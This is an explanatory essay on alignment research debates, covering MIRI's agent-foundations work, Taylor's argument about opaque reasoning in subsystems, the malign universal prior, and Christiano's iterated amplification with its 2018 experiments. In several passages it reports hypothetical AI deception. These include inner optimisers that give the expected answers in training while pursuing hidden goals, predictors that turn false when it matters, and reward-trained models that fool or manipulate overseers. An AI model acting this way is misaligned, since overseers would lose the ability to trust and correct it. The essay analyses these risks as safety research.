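Nate Soares thought the reconstruction was decent, but he rewrote the premise about minor mistakes. In his version, designers can make many mistakes early on that look small but leave the finished system extremely difficult to align. He compared these to a decision made in the early 1970s by the designers of the programming language C, who marked the end of a piece of text with a "null" character when they could have stored its length at the beginning. If the marker is missing, or the text is longer than the space set aside for it, a carelessly written program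 keeps copying and overwrites whatever comes next in memory. Such overwriting is still a major source of security holes decades later.

Soares also denied that an AI has to be free of bugs, or proven safe, before it is worth running. He expected any large piece of software to have many trivial flaws. He thought a serious flaw would most likely stop the system from working. Another likely result was misalignment so obvious that the developers would know not to deploy the system. He thought a safety-conscious team would most likely fail either by getting stuck before reaching AGI, or by seeing that its system was misaligned and being unable to fix it in a reasonable time.

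These corrections make the argument more believable, but it now needs a premise about why anyone would deploy a system they can see is misaligned. A team that notices the problem and gets stuck does not cause a catastrophe unless somebody deploys such a system anyway, perhaps because a less careful competitor is close behind.

Soares put less weight than Dewey on problems that nobody has foreseen. He had several foreseeable kinds of failure in mind: a system might push towards extreme solutions, have an objective that matches its designers' wishes only while it is weak, or have an incentive to mislead its programmers. But he did not match each research topic to one of these failures. MIRI worked on logical uncertainty because any system that reasons realistically about the physical world will face it, and Soares expected a better understanding of such reasoning to help with many failures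 at once. Dewey replied that this looked like choosing problems without using concrete failures at all. His complaint was fair, because it is hard to tell how much a theorem improves safety if nobody can say which failure it makes less likely.

### Reasoning that the designers do not understand

Jessica Taylor's version of the argument is more specific about what goes wrong. She distinguished an AI system's top-level reasoning, which its designers understand, from its subsystem reasoning. The top level produces the subsystem reasoning, and by default the designers do not understand the algorithms involved.

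AlphaGo, the Go-playing program, has both top-level and subsystem reasoning. At the top level, it searches through possible moves, plays games against itself and adjusts its weights by gradient descent, and its designers understand all of these procedures. But the search relies on a neural network to pick out promising moves. Whatever the network does to pick them out is subsystem reasoning, which might include some sort of prediction of where each move will lead.

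Taylor was concerned with consequentialist reasoning, which means choosing actions by working out their consequences. People are good at this. They carry out plans that take years, predict what other people will do, and work out how to write a computer program. In 2017 she judged that AI systems could not do it well. Her argument has five steps:

1. The first AI systems capable of a pivotal act (roughly, an action large enough to decide how the arrival of advanced AI turns out) will use good consequentialist reasoning.
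2. The default path of AI development will not produce good consequentialist reasoning at the top level.
3. Therefore, on the default path, these systems will have good consequentialist reasoning in their subsystems but not at the top level.
4. Consequentialist reasoning in a subsystem will probably come with a more or less random goal, which will not be aligned with human interests.
5. Therefore, the default path will lead to powerful systems with the wrong goals, and these will cause a catastrophe.

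HRAD researchers hoped to change the default path. If good reasoning has a simple core and theorists can find it, designers can put a core they understand at the system's top level. Taylor noted that they would still have to point it at the right objective, so HRAD could not solve the whole alignment problem. She also admitted that nobody had made a clean argument for studying decision theory and MIRI's other topics in particular. Researchers could instead study good reasoning by, for instance, thinking about how to train agents that plan with a model of the world. The choice of topics rested mostly on intuitions that were hard to spell out.

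### The malign universal prior

Taylor used Solomonoff induction to argue that even a simple system can surprise its designers like this. Solomonoff induction is the ideal predictor inside AIXI, and its weighting in favour of shorter programs is called the universal prior. Its top level fits on one line, but Taylor thought that with enough computation, opaque reasoners inside the programs would come to dominate the predictions.

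The argument goes back to a 2016 blog post by Christiano, according to *Am I confused about the malign universal prior argument*, and Mark Xu later filled in the steps in *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*. *Some problems with making induction benign, and approaches to them* describes a situation in which it would matter. People feed a predictor bits from a sensor and ask it for the next ones, which a person in a sealed room will produce after thinking for a year. A good predictor would give them the results of that year's thought in advance, and they might base important decisions on those results.

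*Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* calls the universe in which this happens Predictoria and a second, hypothetical universe Adversaria.

1. Some of the programs that the predictor considers simulate whole universes from simple laws of physics. One of them simulates Adversaria, where intelligent life evolves and acquires enormous computing power.
2. The inhabitants of Adversaria want to influence other universes. They run simulations of decision-makers like those in Predictoria, including everything that the sensor has recorded.
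3. The program "run Adversaria and report what this simulated sensor shows" therefore fits all the data so far, and the predictor keeps it as a hypothesis.
4. When an important decision comes up, the inhabitants change what the simulated sensor shows next. If their program has enough weight, the predictor's forecast changes too, and people in Predictoria act on it.

Whether the program has enough weight depends on how long it is compared with an honest description of Predictoria:

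honest length = Predictoria's laws + its starting conditions + the location of the sensor

adversarial length = Adversaria's laws + its starting conditions + the location of the simulated sensor

If the adversarial program were ten bits shorter than the honest one, it would count 1,024 times as much. Its detour through another universe adds bits, but it needs fewer bits to pick out the source of the data. The universal prior doesn't assume that anybody is using it, so the data could be coming from the inside of a star or a cloud of dust, and the honest program needs bits to specify a sensor that belongs to a decision-maker. The adversarial program can leave out most of this information because Adversaria's inhabitants simulate only decision-makers. Nobody knows whether this saves more bits than the detour adds.

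*Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* is by someone who had dismissed the argument and then came to think it had no obvious logical flaw. But the argument requires Adversaria to be simple, produce intelligent life fairly quickly, and have plenty of spare computing power. Its inhabitants also have to care a great deal about universes they will never visit. The adversarial hypotheses lose weight each time the interference they predict fails to happen. The writer guessed that the universal prior "probably isn't malign 'in practice'" and wasn't sure the question mattered for alignment.

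Nobody can run Solomonoff induction, so any practical danger would have to come from versions that a computer can run. A commenter on the essay suggested considering only programs below some length and running time. Such a predictor's total error has a limit that depends on the length of the best program it considers. Another commenter replied that this would not rule out a program with goals of its own. Such a program could predict correctly until a false prediction would matter.

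A hostile program also has to be a more efficient predictor than the system that contains it. *Am I confused about the malign universal prior argument* expressed doubt that the efficiency gap would be large enough, but a reply argued that such gaps are common because a problem nearly always has faster and slower algorithms.

Taylor's argument works without Adversaria, because it needs only the more general possibility that designers understand a search completely and still do not know what kind of reasoning it will find. Hubinger and colleagues raised the same possibility about gradient descent two years later, when they described inner optimisers.

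### Doubts about Taylor's premises

Taylor wrote her argument down after talking to the researcher Owen Cotton-Barratt, who then commented on each step. He was most sceptical of the premise that the first systems capable of pivotal acts will need good consequentialist reasoning. He expected them to reason about consequences only within certain domains, like AlphaGo, which in some sense considers what its moves will lead to but has no conception of consequences in the physical world. He thought this made limiting a system's domain a promising approach, though he noted that some domains are broad enough for a misbehaving system to do great harm.

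Taylor was also somewhat sceptical of the premise, and thought the answer depended on how much general reasoning helps a project compete. Another commenter asked what the premise was for, since a system that reasoned badly about consequences could also have the wrong goal.

Cotton-Barratt was torn about the claim that a subsystem's goal will be more or less random. He first thought that training, by selecting for systems that do the task, should often push the goal towards something reasonable, but the Solomonoff example surprised him and made him less sure. Taylor replied that selection constrains goals very little because of instrumental convergence: an agent with a different goal will also do well at the task if it needs to pass the test first. She allowed that an agent's goal might come to match its task if its reproductive success was tied directly to performance, but thought this unlikely.

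He also noticed that the premises don't fully support the conclusion. Misaligned goals lead to catastrophe if the systems are extremely powerful, but less clearly so if their power is modest. An AI might also be able to stabilise the world before any AI is able to destroy it.

Soares, commenting on the same argument, objected that it could be read as claiming that powerful AI must contain the simple core of good reasoning. He found this claim plausible but did not rest his case on it. He thought that good consequentialist reasoning has a short description, and that people who know it will be better placed to build systems whose important reasoning happens in "transparent boxes rather than black boxes". He expected that people could build highly capable systems without this understanding, and that such systems would be much harder to align. If understanding were necessary for capability, he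 wrote, he would be "less worried by a decent margin", presumably because nobody could then build a dangerous AI without first learning what they needed to align it.

If someone later built a very capable AI that nobody understood, that would refute the claim that theory is necessary for building one, but it would not refute Soares, who feared that outcome.

### Four ways that theory could help

Rice and Manheim found that people who defended HRAD meant different things by it, and sorted the justifications into four:

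- Incidental utility: HRAD produces something useful for safety, whether or not other research would produce more. Wei Dai, for instance, thought that work on decision theory could help people understand how an AI with a flawed decision procedure might fail.
- Deconfusion: people are too confused about agency, counterfactuals and related ideas to align an advanced AI, and they can become less confused by working on those ideas directly. MIRI's comparison was with trying to fly a rocket to the Moon before anyone had invented calculus. The final theory need not be precise.
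- Precise specification: researchers can find a theory of rationality exact enough to build an aligned agent from the ground up.
- Prediction: researchers can find a theory so exact that, given any agent at all, including one that somebody trained as a black box, they can predict roughly how it will act.

Precise specification requires a theory that lets people understand and predict at least one advanced AI system in a satisfying way, and the designers can choose which one. Prediction requires much more, because the theory must do this for every AI system, however strange its construction.

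The incidental case is the easiest to defend, but it does little to help a funder choose between HRAD and anything else. Dai worried that HRAD could do harm by speeding up AI capabilities, and gave this as a reason for stopping his own work on decision theory. The other three justifications come with the claim that alignment is hopeless without HRAD, so they also depend on the premise that safety work on ordinary machine learning is unlikely to succeed, which no theorem about ideal agents could establish.

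The classification began as a blog post, riceissa's *Plausible cases for HRAD work, and locating the crux* (2020). Rob Bensinger of MIRI commented that deconfusion and precise specification sounded approximately right to him. He rejected prediction because he didn't expect anyone to have the theory it requires during the critical period when AGI is new. He added that he hadn't checked this with MIRI's researchers, who had different ideas about how the world might get aligned AGI. Of the researchers that Rice and Manheim quote, Soares and Abram Demski made something like the deconfusion case. Demski also expected that people could eventually build agents from the ground up.

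Outside MIRI, John Wentworth defended the prediction case, writing that he was mainly working towards it and expected the problem to be solvable. He compared it to statistical mechanics. Physicists could in principle calculate how a gas behaves from quantum mechanics, but in practice they can predict little of interest without the higher-level theory. Vanessa Kosoy, who has her own programme of theoretical alignment research, thought the aim too ambitious because Rice's theorem (named after a different Rice) rules out any general method for deciding how an arbitrary program will behave. She thought a theory would need at least some constraints on how people design the agent.

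### Has a complete description ever fixed a real system?

Dewey found no case in which a complete axiomatic description of an AI system had helped anyone predict, explain or fix a problem in a real system, or design one that avoided the problem. AIXI and Solomonoff induction, which are very close to what HRAD aims to produce, did not seem to have been applicable to real systems. Two accomplished machine learning researchers told him that AIXI was a useful source of inspiration, but MIRI was promising much more than inspiration.

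He also gave reasons why the theory might never apply. An ideal description might take too much computation to use, and approximating it might destroy the properties that made it attractive. The theory might also be true of a system but useless. For example, one could perhaps describe a neural network that predicts its future inputs as an approximation of Solomonoff induction, and learn nothing about how it works or when it will fail.

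Soares replied that AIXI was a poor test because it combined ideas the field was already using, such as complexity penalties and search through possible moves, and the combination added little for someone who knew the parts. He had in mind theory like Claude Shannon's work on information, Turing's on computation, and Thomas Bayes's on probability. Bayesian arguments help people design and justify machine learning methods, and he expected a good theory of logical uncertainty to help similarly.

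This is a reasonable defence of basic theory, but it lowers the standard, since none of the three produced a complete description of an intelligent agent. *Goalpost for usefulness of HRAD work* describes this pattern in the debate, in which advocates cite Turing and Shannon while critics ask for axiomatic descriptions that people use on machine learning systems. The two sides apply different standards, so both can be right.

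The historical examples also have a selection problem, which came up again in 2025. Altair (2025), in *Agent foundations*, wrote that it was hard even to think how experiments would be relevant to his research. An anonymous commenter objected that people remember the elegant mathematics that proved useful and forget the far larger amount that didn't. A second commenter, aysja, answered that most experiments are forgotten too, and that a few theoretical successes, such as Turing machines and Einstein's thought experiments, account for a large share of scientific progress. The first commenter replied that these ideas ended up close to the truth because scientists later tested them. I. J. Good's puzzle about uncertain mathematics did lead to a theorem without an experiment, but the theorem alone cannot show whether it describes any machine that people will build.

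Sterkenburg (2026) writes that researchers now regularly bring in Solomonoff induction as a "potential piece in the puzzle" of understanding deep learning, and cites six papers from 2024 and 2025. This weakens Dewey's impression that the idea has no connection with modern systems, but it does not yet meet his challenge to find a case where such a description helped somebody predict or fix a fault.

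### Theories that have to reach across several levels

Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, objected that MIRI's theories were too far from the systems they were meant for. People build complicated things in levels, and each level lets them ignore the details of the one below. A programmer who adds two numbers in Python can rely on getting their sum. In C, the programmer also has to remember that the result may be too large for the space that holds it. An abstraction that needs such caveats is "leaky", and leaks become a serious problem when people build further levels on top. Engineers can build a search engine on logic gates because the gates behave so predictably that the engineers don't have to think about them.

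Shah argued that an imprecise theory can support things one level above it, but hardly ever two. Theories of management help people run companies, for example, because they are directly about companies. MIRI's theory would be two levels below AGI, because it would have to change how people do machine learning, which would then have to change the AGI they built. He expected MIRI's theories always to be too imprecise for this, though he held that view with weak confidence. He made an exception for work that is directly about AGI, such as showing what is wrong with the idea that people could simply unplug it.

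David Manheim, who later wrote the paper with Rice, disagreed about what precision does. He thought that every abstraction loses some predictive power, even when the underlying theory is exact, but that a good theory lets people calculate how much. Economists know that people are not perfectly rational, but they can begin to estimate how wrong the rational model is, and so can build theories of whole markets on it. Behavioural economics describes individuals better, but Manheim thought it partly useless for this purpose because nobody can quantify its errors. By this standard, a theory of rationality could be wrong in places and still support several levels of abstraction, as long as it came with estimates of its own error. Shah said elsewhere that he would be surprised if mathematical theories of embedded agents came with usefully tight estimates, since theories of how deep learning generalises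 mostly do not.

Demski answered that safety does not require a theory that predicts everything accurately. Computer security experts rarely have an exact model of their attackers. They look for a security argument that depends on a few assumptions, each very likely to be true. Shah replied that those assumptions have to be about the system people build, and that an imprecise theory two levels away cannot make anyone confident in them.

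Shah had the stronger argument about MIRI's existing theorems, because nobody had shown how to get from them to assumptions about a trained network. But Kosoy suggested a way to connect theory to practice more closely. Q-learning, a method for learning how valuable each action is, has been proven to converge on the right answer. Deep Q-learning replaces its table of values with a neural network. Kosoy knew of no such proof for deep Q-learning, but its inventors designed it by analogy with Q-learning. Alignment researchers could likewise prove that an impractical algorithm is aligned and then build a practical one that closely resembles it. Shah was more optimistic about plans of this sort, because they are about the AI system people will eventually build.

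### Is reasoning more like momentum or like fitness?

Richard Ngo asked whether a theory of rationality would describe something more like momentum or more like evolutionary fitness. Physicists can define momentum with an equation and prove things about it. Fitness is indispensable to biology, but it can't be defined this way because it depends on nearly everything about an organism's body, genes and surroundings. Ngo called the mindset in which intelligence resembles momentum "realism about rationality". People with this mindset find it natural to think that there is an ideal decision theory, or that a simple and powerful framework describes intelligence in general. He was sceptical, mainly because intelligence looks messy in humans, animals and neural networks.

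Demski, who was working on this kind of theory, agreed that rationality was more like fitness but did not think this counted against studying it. Biologists could not write down an equation for a given animal's fitness, but they were still much better off with the theory of evolution, and the theory of kin selection builds on the concept of fitness. Shah answered that someone who wants to know how antidepressants work should study what happens when an animal takes one, and that developing a better account of fitness would be a roundabout way to find out.

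Ngo then restated his objection. MIRI often studied what happens as intelligence increases without limit, and he doubted that the limit made sense. "Fitter" is a useful word, but it is hard to say what a perfectly fit organism would be. It might live forever, or have infinitely many children, and thinking about it probably wouldn't have led anyone to the theory of evolution. "Perfectly rational" could be just as meaningless, even if "more intelligent" is a useful term.

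Demski partly agreed. He said that MIRI had inherited the idea of perfect rationality from Bayesian decision theory and was trying to dismantle it. Logical induction, for example, is a theory of how a reasoner with limited computing power improves over time. He acknowledged that it still needs a massive amount of computing power, because MIRI started with the ideal and tried to make it more realistic. Ngo thought this approach would make little progress if the ideal itself was incoherent.

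Ngo later wrote that his position had shifted "dramatically" and that he now endorsed something very close to the realism he had criticised. He was the objection's best-known advocate, but his change of mind does not refute it. Demski's reply suggests that the dispute was never mainly about whether rationality is messy. He shared Shah's pessimism about whether the theory would arrive in time to affect real systems. He worked on it anyway because he was even more pessimistic about managing without it, and because he thought he was better suited to this work than to other kinds.

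### Where the trained models of 2025 and 2026 bear on the argument

The premise that has held up best is Taylor's prediction that capable reasoning would end up inside the network. The developers of today's large models understand the training procedure and can describe the architecture in full, but they did not write the reasoning that the network uses to plan work or write computer programs. Programming was one of Taylor's examples of what AI could not yet do well. Some models write out their steps in words before they answer, which gives people something to inspect, but the process that chooses the words is still inside the network. Taylor had considered the hope that the top level would keep doing most of the reasoning, as the search did in AlphaGo, but for large language models that hope has mostly failed.

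A single one of these models can now work on law, medicine and software, which is also evidence against Cotton-Barratt's expectation that reasoning would stay within narrow domains. But working in many domains is not the same as fully general consequentialist reasoning. None of these models has performed a pivotal act, so the premise about what such an act requires remains untested.

The claim about random goals is harder to defend. The fact that a network is opaque doesn't show that it has a goal, let alone a random one. Soares has predicted that the first minds humanity makes will be "a terrible spaghetti-code mess", with no clearly separate goal that the rest of the mind pursues, and that what they end up doing will depend on how they resolve their internal conflicts. The anonymous critic in the debate under Altair's essay quoted this against MIRI's side and asked what use a theory of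 agents would be for a system that is not much like an agent. Taylor's conclusion could still hold, because a mind that resolves its conflicts unpredictably may be just as dangerous as one that had a random goal from the start. But a theory of tidy, goal-directed agents would be harder to apply to such a mind.

Large trained models have therefore strengthened MIRI's diagnosis but made its remedy harder to use. Companies have built capable systems without understanding how those systems reason, as Soares expected they could. Precise specification would now require somebody to design a different kind of AI from scratch and make it good enough to compete. Deconfusion is a more modest goal, since clearer concepts might help people study existing networks. But its defenders have to show that ideas from the theory of ideal agents are better for this than ideas from studying the networks themselves.

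## How is iterated amplification supposed to work?

Iterated amplification focuses on a network's training signal, the correct answers or scores that gradient descent uses to adjust the weights. Christiano accepted that the trained network would be opaque, and the method does not require anyone to understand the reasoning inside it. If the signal for every task reflected what a careful and well-informed person would want, the network might learn to do what that person would want.

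Nobody knows how to get such a signal for hard tasks. A program can score a game of Go, and a person can label a photograph. But Christiano and colleagues point out that nobody can reliably judge which of two designs for a city's transit system is better by looking at them, and that waiting to see how each performs would take about ten years. Developers in this position usually use a proxy, something easy to measure that tends to correlate with what they want. Proxies become dangerous when a capable system maximises them. If the proxy is users' reported satisfaction, for example, the system may learn to manipulate users into giving high ratings.

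### The loop

The method starts with a human, H, and a weak model, A[0]. Each round then has two steps:

1. **Amplification.** H takes a question, splits it into smaller ones, puts each of these to a copy of the current model A[n], and combines the answers. The label Amplify(H, A[n]) stands for the whole arrangement of H and the copies.
2. **Distillation.** Developers collect many questions together with the answers that Amplify(H, A[n]) gave. They train a new model, A[n+1], to give those answers directly.

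A[n+1] then takes the place of A[n], and the next round begins.

*Capability amplification* (Christiano, posting as paulfchristiano, 2019) gives a small example of the first step. Someone asks whether table salt or table sugar is more soluble in water, which the model can't answer by itself. H asks the model how people measure solubility, then how much salt will dissolve in a litre of water (360 grams), then how much sugar will (2 kilograms). H can then reply that sugar is about six times more soluble.

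A simpler example shows what happens over many rounds. Suppose H can only split a list in half and add two numbers, and A[0] can only return the number in a list of one. H receives the list 3, 5 and splits it. Two copies of A[0] return 3 and 5, and H answers 8. After training on many such answers, A[1] can sum any list of two. In the next round, H receives 3, 5, 2, 7, gets 8 and 9 from two copies of A[1], and answers 17. Each round doubles the length of the list the model can sum, so A[10] can sum 1,024 numbers, although H never does more than one split and one addition per question.

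Without distillation, people would have to do 1,023 additions every time somebody wanted the total of 1,024 numbers. A[10] gives the total in a single run, using as much computation as an ordinary network. Christiano and colleagues expected that the trained model would generally not follow the human's decomposition, and saw this as an advantage, because solving a problem in separate pieces can be much less efficient than considering it as a whole. A[10] might, for instance, add the numbers from left to right. The drawback is that people can read the tree of subquestions but learn little from it about how the finished network reasons.

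### The resemblance to AlphaGo Zero

DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo Zero learned through a similar loop, as did its successor AlphaZero. AlphaGo Zero's network estimates which moves are promising and who will win. Before each move, the program runs 1,600 steps of search guided by these estimates, and the search usually finds a better move than the network would have picked. Training then teaches the network to predict what the search will choose. As the network improves, so does the search, so the network's training target keeps improving too. *AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification* compares the search to amplification and the training to distillation.

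The big difference is that the rules of Go determine who won. Somebody wins even if both players play badly, and this result keeps correcting the network's guesses. Amplification has no such external reward, so the only standard for a good answer is how H splits questions and combines the replies. If H believes that 7 plus 8 is 16, every later model will learn this too, and nothing in the loop will correct it.

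In the discussion under the essay, one commenter agreed that AlphaGo Zero is better grounded than amplification and more likely to be stable, and said this was part of the motivation for the 2018 experiments.

### HCH, the ideal limit

HCH is a hypothetical machine that answers any question exactly as a person, H, would if H could consult that same machine. H can then consult a copy of H, who can consult further copies, and so on without end. Christiano named it HCH, for "Humans Consulting HCH", after Yudkowsky suggested a recursive acronym. To add a list of 1,024 numbers, HCH can be a tree of 2,047 people, in which 1,023 each split a list in two and add the two subtotals, and the 1,024 at the bottom each read out one number.

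Nobody can build HCH. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* notes that a model trained to imitate the amplified human would reach it only with unlimited data, an infinitely large network and unlimited training time. HCH is useful because it lets us consider two questions apart from the details of machine learning: whether such a tree of people could do the work we want from advanced AI, and whether we would be happy with how it behaved. Even though the tree contains only people, the answer to the second question depends on which people they are and what approach they follow.

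For the first question, *Capability amplification* introduces the idea of reachability. A policy is a rule for what to do in each situation. One policy is reachable from another if a chain of policies connects them and each policy in the chain is no better than the amplified version of the one before. Summing 1,024 numbers is reachable from A[0], but finding the largest number in a list is not, because H in this example never compares two numbers, however many rounds of splitting and adding there are. Christiano called such a barrier an obstruction. He wanted researchers to look for better ways to amplify and for new obstructions at the same time, until they knew which policies the method could reach and which it never could.

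### Can people split up real problems?

Factored cognition is the hypothesis that hard thinking can be split into small pieces, each done by someone who sees little of the whole. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) credits the term to Ought, a non-profit that ran experiments on the question. The paper describes a human who divides a difficult task into parts that each take a manageable amount of time. If the hypothesis is false, HCH will fail at some important tasks, and so will any model that only learns to imitate it.

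In Christiano and colleagues' transit example, H could ask copies of the model which design is more useful, which costs less, and what might go wrong with each. The question about cost splits into construction, maintenance and disruption to the city, and answering the construction question can start with a search for comparable projects. Combining the answers involves value judgements, such as how much risk is acceptable, and the model is supposed to learn these from H along with everything else. If the question concerns a lot of material, such as a hundred-page design document, H can read small parts of it and leave the rest to the copies.

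OpenAI's *Learning complex goals with iterated amplification* (2018) uses computer security as an example. H splits the defence of a network into questions about attacks on the servers, attacks on the routers, and how the two might interact. A person can directly answer the questions at the bottom of the tree, such as whether one line in a log file looks suspicious. The question about interactions is the worrying one, because answering it may require someone to understand both kinds of attack at once.

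In Christiano's own, harder test case, a group of people who have never encountered calculus must write a very good textbook on general relativity, and each of them works for only one day. Perhaps nobody can learn the theory in a day. The group would then have to write correct sentences about relativity although no member understands it, with the understanding spread across many people. Christiano thought this sounded hard.

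Christiano and colleagues still considered the hypothesis likely, based on a comparison between the copies and a human organisation. The collaboration does not have to be efficient, because the next model has something to learn even if ten copies together do 10 per cent better than one. The copies can work one after another, which helps with tasks that cannot be done in parallel. Human organisations also often outperform individuals despite career concerns and office politics, which the copies do not have.

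The comparison is encouraging, but it supports a weaker claim than the method needs. Employees stay for years, learn on the job and read whole documents, while a member of HCH starts afresh with each question. A gain of 10 per cent is enough for one round, but every round has to produce some gain, including the late rounds, when the copies already know far more than H.

### How errors build up

So far the list example has assumed perfect arithmetic. Suppose instead that each addition is right 99 per cent of the time, that errors are independent, and that a single error spoils the total. Suppose also that each model copies the amplified system exactly, mistakes included. Let *s*(*n*) be the chance that A[*n*] gives the right total for a list of 2^*n* numbers. The two halves and the final addition must all be right, so

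*s*(*n* + 1) = 0.99 × *s*(*n*)²

The tree contains 2^*n* − 1 additions, so if A[0] never misreads a number, *s*(*n*) is 0.99 raised to that power. For a list of 8 numbers, there are 7 additions, and the total is right about 93 per cent of the time. For a list of 1,024, it is right about once in 29,000 attempts.

The standard remedy is redundancy. Let three workers do every addition and take the majority answer. A wrong answer can now win only if at least two of the three are wrong, so the error rate is at most

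3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³ = 0.000298

or about 1 in 3,400. The table compares the chance of a correct total with and without the vote.

| Length of list | Additions | One worker per addition | Majority of three per addition |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 99% | 99.97% |
| 8 | 7 | 93% | 99.8% |
| 128 | 127 | 28% | 96% |
| 1,024 | 1,023 | 0.003% | 74% |

A second layer, with three such groups voting on each addition, raises the last figure to about 99.97 per cent. The votes have to take place at every addition, because three separate attempts at the whole list of 1,024 would almost certainly all be wrong, and a vote between them would be useless.

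This depends on the errors being independent. Suppose the model always gets a sum wrong when both numbers end in 7. With random final digits this happens 1 per cent of the time, the same error rate as before. But three copies of the model will all fail on the same sums, so the vote doesn't help. Copies of one network are especially likely to fail in this way because they learned from the same data.

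Christiano distinguished reliability amplification from security amplification. Reliability amplification combines agents that occasionally fail at random into a system that fails less often. Security amplification deals with agents that fail on particular inputs, such as a misleading argument that would corrupt anyone who read it. For security amplification, he proposed showing each copy of H very little at a time. He guessed that a set of 10^8 possible inputs would probably be safe and that 10^30 probably would not. The smaller set allows roughly ten words of ordinary English. This makes factored cognition a much bolder hypothesis, since H may no longer be able to read even a full paragraph.

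Reliability amplification is also harder for judgements than for sums, because a question about what to do may have many good answers and a majority may never form. Christiano suggested that three agents discuss the question and each propose an action. They then vote for every proposal they find acceptable, and the system picks at random among the proposals with the most votes. If one agent is malicious, this works only if the other two recognise good proposals at least somewhat better than chance. If there are 99 good answers and one bad one, and agents who favour different good answers cannot agree on any of them, no vote can push the error rate below 1 per cent.

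The agents also need similar abilities, because a malicious agent that is much cleverer than the others could get its way even when outnumbered. Checking one another takes time away from working on the question, so the group gives up some capability to become more reliable. Christiano hoped that alternating the two kinds of amplification would improve both capability and reliability, which he considered plausible but far from certain.

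### The safety claim

The argument that the final model will be aligned has the form of a proof by induction:

1. A[0] is aligned.
2. If A[n] is aligned, so is Amplify(H, A[n]).
3. If Amplify(H, A[n]) is aligned, so is A[n+1], the model distilled from it.
4. Therefore every model in the series is aligned, however capable it becomes.

Christiano used "aligned" to mean something close to corrigibility, where the model tries to help its user and to keep the user in control. A model can make honest mistakes and still be aligned, as in his general definition.

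The first premise assumes that H is trying to be helpful and not, say, to impose a religion on the world. It also assumes that the starting model, A[0], is safe. Developers could train A[0] to imitate H closely, or start with a network that answers at random, in which case H would do all the useful work at first.

The second premise is that a helpful person and many helpful copies form a helpful system. They might not, for example if the copies' summaries lead H to conclusions that nobody intended. The copies must also stay helpful when H gives them more important questions than they have handled before. In an exchange that MIRI published, Christiano denied relying on the idea that a system made of aligned parts must itself be aligned. "Unalignment isn't a thing that magically happens", he wrote, because it comes from specific optimisation pressures. He planned to build weak agents without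 such pressures, combine them in a way that adds capability but doesn't introduce those pressures, and repeat. Critics doubt that anyone can do this.

The third premise assumes that a model that gives the same answers as the amplified system also has its intentions. An inner optimiser could violate this assumption by giving the expected answers throughout training while pursuing another goal. *An overview of 11 proposals* therefore combines amplification with regular inspections, in which a human with access to an earlier version of the model examines the newer one for signs of deception. The inspectors would be at least as capable as the system the model is learning to imitate. But the model might become more capable than that system, or hiding deception might be easier than detecting it.

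The argument for iterated amplification resembles a mathematical induction, except that each step holds only with some probability, so the risk of failure grows with each round. If every round had a 99 per cent chance of preserving alignment, ten rounds would preserve it about 90 per cent of the time. Christiano therefore considered reliability amplification necessary for any version of the method that distils by imitation.

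### Distillation by imitation or by reward

In distillation by imitation, A[n+1] learns to predict the answers that Amplify(H, A[n]) gives. In distillation by reward, A[n+1] proposes its own answers and is trained with reinforcement learning on the scores that Amplify(H, A[n]) gives them.

Training with reward can make a model more capable than imitation can, because judging an answer is often easier than producing one. Someone who could never have found a proof may be able to check it. Reward is also less sensitive to occasional mistakes by the overseer. If scores run from 0 to 1 and the overseer makes a random mistake 1 per cent of the time, the average score for any action changes by at most 0.01, so training still discourages terrible actions. A model that imitates the overseer perfectly will copy the mistakes too.

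But a model that maximises a score will produce whatever scores highest, which may be an answer that fools the human overseer. This is another case of edge instantiation, with the overseer as the target of exploitation. A model that only imitates has no such incentive, and its ideal limit is HCH, where people do all the thinking. The safety argument is therefore simplest for imitation, but Christiano and colleagues suspected that many important applications would use reward.

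### The experiments of 2018

Christiano and colleagues tested the loop on five problems about structured data. They replaced the human with a short program, H, that could split each problem into parts. The last column of the table shows how many times they had to call H during training.

| Task | Question | How H splits it | Calls to H |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permutation powering | Where does an item end up if you apply the same reshuffling of 64 items many times? | Find where it is after half the reshuffles, then apply the other half. | 7,000 |
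| Sequential assignments | What is the value of a variable in a chain of 64 definitions? | Look up its definition and ask for the values of the variables in it. | 6,000 |
| Wildcard search | What do a function's values add up to over all six-digit binary strings that fit a pattern with gaps? | Fill the first gap with 0, then with 1, and add the two results. | 10,000 |
| Shortest path | How many steps separate two points in a network of 64 points and 128 one-way links? | Find the first point on the route, ask for the distance from there, and add one. | 24,000 |
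| Union find | What label belongs to the group of connected points that contains this one? | Find a point on the way to the labelled one and ask for that point's label. | 20,000 |

Wildcard search is close to the list example, since each gap in the pattern doubles the number of values to add.

The experiments trained a single model, X, throughout, whereas the simple description uses a separate model for each round. Four processes ran at once. In the first, H answered sampled questions with help from X, and the researchers recorded every subquestion and answer. In the second, another network, H′, learned from these records to predict what H would do. In the third, H′ took H's place and worked with X to produce many answers. In the fourth, X learned to give those answers directly. Using H′ greatly reduced the number of calls to H, each of which would take a person's time in a real application.

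X began by answering at random, so its replies to H's early subquestions were mostly useless. But H could answer the easiest questions without X, by looking up single facts in the data. X learned those answers, which let H answer slightly harder questions, and so on. The researchers started with problems of size 8 and increased the size, up to 64, whenever X predicted at least 85 per cent of its training answers.

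They compared the results with ordinary supervised learning, in which the same kind of network trains on the true answers. Amplification learned all five tasks with at worst a modest slowdown, and used about twice as much computation per question. Supervised learning needed tens of millions of true answers, whereas amplification needed between 6,000 and 24,000 calls to H, without being given the true answers to the full problems. OpenAI's stated aim was to match supervised learning with less information, and the method came close.

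This result was significant because a model that learns from its own copies could easily have made no progress. X was always a little less accurate than the amplified system it imitated, and that system was a little less accurate on each level of questions than X was on the level below. But these losses did not grow as they do in the list example. One likely reason is that a network can learn the general rule behind its training answers without copying every mistake in them. H also did some checking. In the shortest-path task, it considered two candidates for the first step, rejected any that was not next to the starting point, and asked which of the remaining ones was closer to the goal.

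Christiano and colleagues acknowledged several limits of their experiments. No human took part, so the experiments provide no evidence on whether people can break down interesting real problems, or whether a network could learn the messy ways they would do it. Every task had a known correct answer for checking the results, while the method is meant for tasks that have none. They tested only distillation by imitation. They also started with a set of questions that already covered all the necessary subquestions, which a designer would normally have to work out.

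The experiments also did not test the safety induction, because neither the script nor a small network that traces paths through a graph has intentions that a round of training could corrupt. The experiments are good evidence that the loop can be stable without an external reward. Evidence about factored cognition and alignment has to come from later work with people and language models.

### Other ways to extend a human judge

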